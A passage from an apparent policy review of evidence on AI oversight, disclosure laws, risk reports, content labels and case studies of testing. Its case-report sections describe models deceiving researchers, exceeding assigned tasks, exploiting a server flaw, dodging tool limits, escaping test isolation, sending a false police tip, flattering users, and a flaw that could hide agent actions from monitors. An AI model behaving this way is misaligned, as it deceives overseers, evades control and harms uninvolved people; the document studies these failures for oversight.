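Sorting the work by risk is another option, and MASAI shows that it can succeed. The Swedish screening programme also cut human reading by almost half, but the researchers could count the cancers that everyone missed because they followed the women until the next screening. He's company had no comparable count of the defects that got past its automated reviewers. It could get one by having people fully review a random sample of the changes that no one normally reads. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes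 may skip human review, and monitor the code that people no longer check.

### Information, time, feedback and authority

How people used independent information explains more of these results than their formal authority does. The Pittsburgh-area call screeners needed a supervisor's permission to override some scores, but they still resisted the faulty ones because they had heard the caller. The bail judges needed no permission and had reports with details that the algorithm did not use, but most judges made the results worse. The few who improved on the algorithm seem to have made better use of such details. Authority is still necessary, since a screener whose supervisor always refused permission could not have overridden those scores.

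The effect of time on oversight is harder to assess because none of these studies randomly assigned how much time people had. Five-minute hearings and a doubled review load could plausibly cause poor oversight, but extra time helps only if people use it to learn something new. In Recchia's experiment with freelancers, twenty minutes of research per question mostly made people more confident in the AI's answers.

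Overseers often get distorted feedback on their decisions. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but never about a detained one who would have caused no trouble, so learning from experience alone could push judges towards too much detention. Code reviewers have a similar problem if nobody tells them which of their approved changes later failed. Yu and colleagues propose showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside data on later defects, rotating reviewers, and rechecking long runs of approvals. These proposals are sensible, but the study did not test them.

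The differences between judges also make it hard to write one rule for everyone. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the most skilled judges should stay free to override the algorithm, while others might do better to follow it. A court would first need enough cases to tell the two groups apart, and would have to explain to a defendant why one judge may depart from a recommendation when another may not. A court could more easily defend teaching the weaker judges to ask about what the better ones consider, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, and it could test this training on a random half of its judges.

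## Studies of disclosure: who complies, who reads and what changes

Applicants, customers and regulators often know only what an AI system's developer or user discloses about the system. Researchers have mostly checked whether these disclosures exist. Few have been able to check whether they are accurate, and hardly any have measured whether they make people safer.

### What AI developers publish

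*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and tests, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. One indicator is whether the developer has measured and published how much of its test material was also in the training data. No company did this adequately, so outsiders can't tell how much a high test score reflects memorization.

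The researchers ask each company for a report on its practices, score it, and discuss the result with the company. Six of the 13 companies had no report of their own in 2025, so the researchers gathered public information about them instead. They used an AI agent to help with the search and checked everything it found.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025 (the paper's abstract gives 40). Much of that fall comes from changes in the index. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers replaced some indicators, made others harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, which averaged about 22 points. Five companies that had averaged about 63 in the 2024 edition were no longer included.

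The table separates these groups, using the company scores from both editions.

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven of those whose scores fell | 54 | 39 |
| The two whose scores rose (IBM and Writer) | 60 | 84 |

Among companies that can be compared, the average score fell by 6 points instead of 17. Even that smaller drop reflects both less disclosure and stricter marking. The better evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 percent.

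The rise in 2024 also needs to be interpreted cautiously, because that was the first year companies could earn points by putting new information in their reports to the index. They did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed the most. On the indicators about data, computing and other inputs, they averaged about five times as many points as the other companies. This fits the economic argument that companies disclose when buyers can demand answers, although companies that sell to businesses may also differ from consumer companies in other ways. The best-known American developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect they want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one.

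Developers disclose least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They usually publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The index measures only how much a company discloses, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its statements are true or that its models are safe.

### New York's hiring law

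A legal duty might produce more disclosure than a request from academics. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring algorithms to have them independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit results and notices to applicants from 391 employers. The students found audit results from 18 (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

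The 95 percent of employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Nobody outside the company can tell which, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

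The audits that employers did publish may also be an unusually favourable sample. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 40 percent of men and 34 percent of women:

impact ratio for women = 34% / 40% = 0.85

A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse ratios may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

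Even with full compliance, the audits could miss the video-interview tool's fault. They compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a problem with accents would show up only if it lowered the scores of a whole ethnic group. An employer that publishes a poor ratio can also legally keep using the tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city department responsible relied largely on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

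Two complaints are weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they were never told about. The gap between one case and 17 is more informative, because both sets of officials examined the same companies. It suggests that the city missed violations it could have found by looking more carefully.

### California's frontier developers

California's SB 53 leaves less room for "null compliance" because it covers only a few large, well-known developers. Eleven months after it took effect, however, nobody seems to have published a count of its filings comparable to the New York study. Outsiders could check whether each developer has posted a safety framework and a report for each new model, but they couldn't count the summaries of risk from internal use, which go only to a state office.

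A count alone would not settle much. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others treats the level of detail the frameworks need as a question California still has to work out. The answer will affect what compliance means. The attorney general can check whether a developer ran a named test that it promised to run before every release, but a developer that promises only "appropriate" testing can comply while doing very little.

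### Checking a risk report against private evidence

Outsiders can rarely check whether a disclosure is accurate. METR could check Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because the company also gave METR a private version and much of the supporting evidence. The disputed passage was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company uses a doubling of the earlier pace of progress as a warning threshold, because AI that helps build its successors could advance faster than people can make it safe.

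In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that the company said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

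METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording accurately stated its best guess but understated the chance that the threshold had been crossed, which a regulator deciding whether to act would have needed to know. The correction came on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the original report.

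This was the second such correction in a year. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR's updated review (2026) said the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on unpublished evidence. In that review, METR also took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make in response.

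METR found these problems because Anthropic gave it access. Similar errors would stay hidden at companies where no outsider has similar access, so the findings don't show that Anthropic's reports are less accurate than its rivals'.

### What redactions remove

METR published its own estimate alongside the review, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

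The evidence left after Anthropic's redactions is too weak to settle the question. Much of it comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only this evidence can't tell a slight speed-up from a near tripling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that data on unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who followed only public releases could more easily have mistaken the change for a single jump.

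Anthropic's concern about helping other developers is a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing the details might increase the risk METR was studying. But Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

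The terms of a review also affect how much readers can infer from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be a favourable sample, like New York's published audits. For the November assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers could at least see where evidence was missing.

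### Who notices a risk report

Specialists read METR's assessment closely but reacted to it differently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the findings and changed his views only slightly.

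At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have influenced this decision, but the order of events doesn't prove that they did, and Anthropic had its own data all along.

A long report can also satisfy a disclosure duty while its most important disclosure goes almost unnoticed. The August report revealed in its fourth section that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the report, and noted that most news coverage had led instead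 with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment.

### Labels on AI-made content

Ordinary readers are more likely to encounter disclosure as a short label on a headline or image. Researchers can test these labels well because they can randomly assign people to see the same item with or without one.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false, but it occurred whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it.

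A label with the same effect on all headlines can do more harm than good if most of them are true. Suppose that 80 of 100 labelled headlines are true, and that the label makes 5 percent of readers stop believing each one. For every 100 people who read them all:

false beliefs prevented: 20 × 5 = 100

true beliefs lost: 80 × 5 = 400

The balance of benefit and harm from labelling would improve if the false headlines were much more dangerous, or if publishers used AI mainly for false ones. Part of the problem is that people assume the label means AI wrote the whole text without human supervision, and Altay and Gilardi's second experiment traced the distrust to this assumption. A newspaper that labelled its text after using AI only to tidy the wording would therefore lose trust for something it had not done.

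Labels can also change beliefs without changing behaviour. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-made images and different labels. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the posts, for example by sharing them.

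When the content is an argument, a label may not even affect what people believe. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some messages were labelled as written by AI, some were labelled as written by a human expert, and some had no label. The messages shifted participants' views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

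These results are compatible. Readers may judge a headline by its source because they can't check it, but judge an argument by its content. If so, labels will do least against AI-written persuasion, one of the things they are supposed to guard against. All three studies were also surveys, so they measured what people said they would share, not what they later shared. Their results also apply only when a label is present, and someone who sets out to deceive has good reason to leave it off.

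### Does fuller documentation change choices?

Developers who build on an existing model or dataset should be better readers of disclosures than the public, because they have the expertise and a practical need. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, asked 23 engineers to think aloud while using a dataset to solve a problem. She had chosen the dataset for its ethical faults. Eleven engineers also had a datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin and contents. They opened and used it, and mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others did.

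This is evidence that good documentation helps experts notice problems, but the study had too few participants to show how often noticing a problem leads an engineer to reject the data.

Liang and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards on the hosting site Hugging Face. A model card is a short description of a model, including details such as its training, uses and limits. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and often left out limitations and test results. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of those models, an indirect measure of users' choices, tended to rise afterwards.

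The rise suggests that users notice documentation and that a developer can gain by providing it, but it does not show that users made better choices. A detailed card might attract people by making a model easier to use, whatever the model's faults. To find out whether documentation protects anybody, researchers would have to give users two models, disclose a serious fault in one, and record how many switched to the other.

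### Whether harm has fallen

The best evidence that publicity improves AI products comes from face analysis. In 2018 an audit named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii as sellers of software that often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested newer versions of the same products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for this group.

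The comparison with companies left out of the first audit makes it more likely that publicity caused the improvement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the named companies weren't chosen at random and may have tuned their software to the kind of photographs in the test. The study also measured mistakes on a benchmark rather than harm to people. But unlike most AI disclosures, this one came from outsiders and ranked named companies on a fault that anyone could understand.

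None of these studies measured harm to people in real use. They show whether documents exist, whether readers believe them, and in one case whether a product improved. For New York's law, the missing figure is the number of suitable applicants whom employers wrongly reject. Researchers could estimate the law's effect by comparing the change in New York with the change in a similar city that has no such law. With invented rates of wrongful rejection:

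effect = (10% − 12%) in New York − (11% − 12%) elsewhere = −1 percentage point

They would need employers' records to do it, as well as some way of judging who was suitable.

Low compliance would make any effect hard to detect. Suppose publishing an audit leads an employer to cut its wrongful rejections by a fifth, a large improvement. If only 5 percent of employers publish, and they handle 5 percent of applications, wrongful rejections across the city fall by just 1 percent. If a study then found no change, the reason could be that disclosure doesn't work or that too few employers published their audits.

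### Groundwork for stronger rules, or a substitute for them?

Supporters of disclosure laws can accept most of this and still argue that disclosure gives legislators and courts information they can use later. Some evidence supports this. Wan and colleagues report that their first index, in 2023, contributed to the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress, though both were themselves about disclosure. Published commitments can also help in court, because a lawyer can compare what a company promised with what it did. And without the public version of METR's assessment, few people would have known to ask for the unredacted one, which Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain, by subpoena if necessary.

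Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and she argues that nobody can develop standards while the evidence stays private and outsiders have to rely on opaque judgement. On this view, publishing conclusions without the evidence does little to prepare for better rules.

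Critics also complain that legislators pass disclosure laws instead of stronger ones. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that legislators had traded away provisions on safety and liability. A company can also point to a disclosure law as proof that the state already regulates it.

Whether disclosure replaced something stronger depends on what would have passed without it. In 2024, California's legislature approved a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. The critics have a stronger case about the provisions dropped from SB 53 before it passed, since some of those might have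 survived if legislators had insisted.

The case for disclosure as groundwork is fairly good where a capable outsider can compare the published claim with private evidence, as METR did. It is poor in New York, where legislators can learn almost nothing from an empty web page about how many employers use hiring algorithms or how well those algorithms work. The city could partly fix this cheaply by making every large employer declare whether it uses one. Failing to declare would then itself be a violation, and an inspector who found a tool the employer had denied using could act on the false statement.

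## Case reports: harms caught, harms missed and harms caused by testing

Case reports follow one system from its first tests to the decision to use or drop it. Unlike a count of published audits, they can show what people inside an organisation checked, who knew about a problem, and whether anyone with the power to act did so.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam began designing its own welfare algorithm, Smart Check, also in 2019, and tried hard to avoid a repeat. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the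 city's attempt.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check, a model trained on 3,400 past investigations, was meant to take over the caseworker's initial screening. It scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, and chose a type of model whose scores can be traced back to individual facts. It hoped to investigate fewer people, keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

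The city's data protection officer, an outside data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, objected. Its comments persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead.

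In May 2022 the city's analysts found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. They corrected this by giving less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants with serious errors in their applications and more to Western ones. They also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm.

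| Who or what chose the applications | More likely to be wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women | The standard for comparison |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men | – |
| Corrected model, internal tests | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally | 20% better than caseworkers |
| Model in the live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals and women | No better than caseworkers |

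The pilot ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. One employee checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the tool in a public register of government algorithms. Staff also received training and written instructions on automation bias.

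The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and its bias had reversed. Lighthouse Reports later found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for. The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

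The live pilot led the city to stop the project, although the model had already passed the city's internal bias test and Deloitte's review. The pilot worked because the city had decided in advance what to measure and had an official willing to act on a bad result.

Publication did much less. Elected city council members learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still lists as an advantage that it selects applications better than staff do, contrary to the pilot's findings. Fear of public criticism may have helped, since Groot Wassink told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him if the algorithm had proved heavily biased.

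Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that officials had used every recommended tool and still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". Supporters of these tools can answer that they exposed the bad idea before it affected many people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, notes that the city went back to using caseworkers, who have their own biases. Dropping Smart Check probably spared some applicants from being investigated needlessly, because the model flagged more people without finding more who warranted investigation. But dropping it did not help the women and Dutch nationals whom caseworkers were already more likely to flag by mistake.

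The pilot was also small. If 3 percent of its 1,600 applications were fraudulent, it included only about 48 fraud cases, though the model was also meant to detect other serious errors. With so few cases, chance could explain part of the difference between the internal tests and the pilot.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the model as planned.

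In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, Beaumont (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent find bugs, but it is dangerous when the agent keeps looking for a way round a restriction.

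The tests found a problem, researchers raised it, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch. Few published cases show so directly that a pre-deployment check can change a release. But the test results aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better one. The company also had other reasons to be cautious. It had paused its most advanced training the week before, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day to discuss safety.

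Nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented. Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, and seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Flaws that government testers found

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that British and American government testers had found in their systems. The American centre, CAISI, found that an attacker could take control of an OpenAI agent that acts on websites for its users. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaw within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute found ways round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the company strengthened those safeguards. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers showed that repairing individual weaknesses would not be enough.

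In these cases the testers knew about the flaws, but only the developers could fix them, and the developers did so. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's agent but found the flaw by attacking the released version, so customers were exposed to it for a time. A check before release would have needed to be longer or better to protect those customers.

UK AISI had expected its tests to be useful in this way. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests that developers could improve their safeguards after hearing which attacks had worked. It also warns that the science was too immature for an outside test to certify a system as safe. One reason is limited time. The institute planned to start with automated tests, which would take one to two weeks including reporting, and to use slower expert tests only if the first results were worrying. If the automated tests raised no concern,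 a flaw that only an expert would find could be missed.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and failed to catch that the new version flattered users excessively. It praised bad ideas, agreed with unfounded doubts and encouraged users to act on anger or impulse.

OpenAI described its pre-release checks in an account published on 2 May. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured it, although some of the company's researchers were studying it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results despite the testers' concerns, and later called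 this the wrong decision.

The checks were all poorly suited to detecting flattery. Among other changes, OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward an answer for agreeing with them, so this training probably made the model more flattering. The trial then measured, in effect, whether users liked the updated model, so a larger trial would have produced the same misleading result with more statistical confidence.

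OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Users soon complained and posted examples online. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI has not established how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users acted on bad advice.

The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is imperfect and the test scores are good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' judgement, add tests for flattery, and let volunteers try some updates before everyone else. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the promise to block launches, though there the tests had found misbehaviour.

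The GPT-4o decision shows that a company can receive a warning from testers and have no rule for how to respond. It doesn't show that testers' doubts are usually right, because testers may feel vaguely uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and companies have no reason to publish those cases. This makes it easy to judge the decision too harshly in hindsight.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

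Michigan went further than Amsterdam and automated accusations of fraud. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days could automatically be found to have committed fraud. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

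Some accusations came from a simple mistake. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over every week. Take a woman who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job:

$6,500 / 13 = $500 a week

The software would conclude that she had earned $500 in each of the seven weeks when she was claiming benefits, and had hidden it.

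Claimants knew they had done nothing wrong, but many learned of the accusation only when the state began taking their money. They often could not reach anyone at the agency. Agency staff could have stopped the system, but for many findings no one there had to review the evidence.

After lawsuits and press reports, the agency reviewed its findings from October 2013 to August 2015. A first review of 22,427 automated findings put the error rate at 93 percent. The full review covered 62,784 findings.

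| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

The total is consistent with the Pulitzer Center investigation's figure of 40,000 falsely accused people. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

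Even a small check would have exposed the problem. A staff member who properly examined the evidence for 20 randomly chosen automated findings would have found about 17 of them wrong.

The error rate was half as high when a person took part, but human oversight may not explain the difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have handled a different kind of case. Even with a person involved, the error rate was 44 percent and the agency made about 10,000 false accusations, so human involvement was not enough to prevent them.

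### When a test reaches the outside world

Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions its model Claude took on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

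On 18 July, Claude submitted a tip through a form for information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," but it had none (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). No detective received the message because the police website's filter treated it as spam (Associated Press, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026).

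According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip. Until then, the police didn't know that an AI model had written the message they received, and Anthropic had not acted on its record of the test. Only an ordinary spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time or casting suspicion on an innocent person.

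Anthropic regards these actions as much less serious than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that all four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

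In a fifth case, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access during a test and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests.

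Like many capability tests, both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. Live internet access also makes a test more realistic. These conditions make a test of hacking ability informative, but they also make an accident more harmful unless the testers contain the model in some other way.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After one of its research models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen network isolation and monitoring. It paused larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August under stricter rules. These changes did not prevent the second escape on 20 September.

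Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes that escape to a configuration error, the same kind of mistake that had connected Claude to the internet. During its second pause, which lasted until 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

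One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, and it could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. In this case, a response to a testing accident made outsiders safer.

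Reuters also reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. In November OpenAI published its new rules for reviewing models during training and while staff use them, but the rules are too recent to have much of a track record.

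### Why cases can't give rates

A single case can disprove a general claim or show that something is possible. Smart Check shows that a model can pass a bias test and still be unfair in use, and Michigan shows that involving a person does not always prevent mass error. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a finished model because of safety tests. The published cases are not a random sample, so they cannot establish how often any of this happens.

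Suppose that developers' tests catch 80 of 100 serious faults. If the developers rarely publish the faults they catch, but users discover and report most of the rest, the tests look useless. If the developers advertise their successes and users rarely notice the failures, the same tests look almost perfect:

| | All faults | Published when developers keep quiet | Published when developers advertise |
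|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| Missed | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Apparent success rate | 80% | 18% | 95% |

Case reports leave out some harms that testing caught and some that it missed. A developer that quietly repairs a fault before launch gains little by describing it. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started to flatter them, so that failure was bound to become public, but a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects sees only the rejection and may not know that the tool made a mistake.

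Developers also decide how much to disclose about the harms they do report. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters, but details of only a few of those incidents are public. In a letter to Anthropic released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress complained that the company had withheld information they requested about its hacking incidents. California's SB 53 limits developers' discretion by requiring them to report critical incidents, but a false tip that ends up in a spam folder is unlikely to qualify.

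Even an honest developer can report only what it has looked for. According to the letter, the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure may well have prompted the review. If so, this is one of the few cases where one company's disclosure of a failure helped uncover failures at another.

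Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company discovered a fourth, from January, in records the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an automated scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found no other incidents as serious as the first four. Incident counts depend partly on whether a company searches, so one that never searched would have reported none and looked safer.

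Calculating a rate requires a count of all tests, including those that found nothing. For the 40 or more evaluations that NIST has announced, CAISI could publish how many found a serious flaw, how many of those flaws the developer fixed before release, and how many launches were delayed, all without revealing technical secrets.

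## Outcome statistics from medical devices, drugs and food inspection

Counts of harm across a whole market include products that never made the news, so they avoid the main weakness of case reports. Few such counts exist for AI outside medicine. For medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the devices it has authorised and keeps a public database of recalls. Records for drugs and restaurants go back further, and researchers have used them to study whether rushed checks cause harm and whether disclosure prevents it.

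### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

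Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of the FDA clearing the device, about double the rate for comparable devices of all kinds. But about 97 percent of devices had no recall in their first year, and 92 percent had none in their first five.

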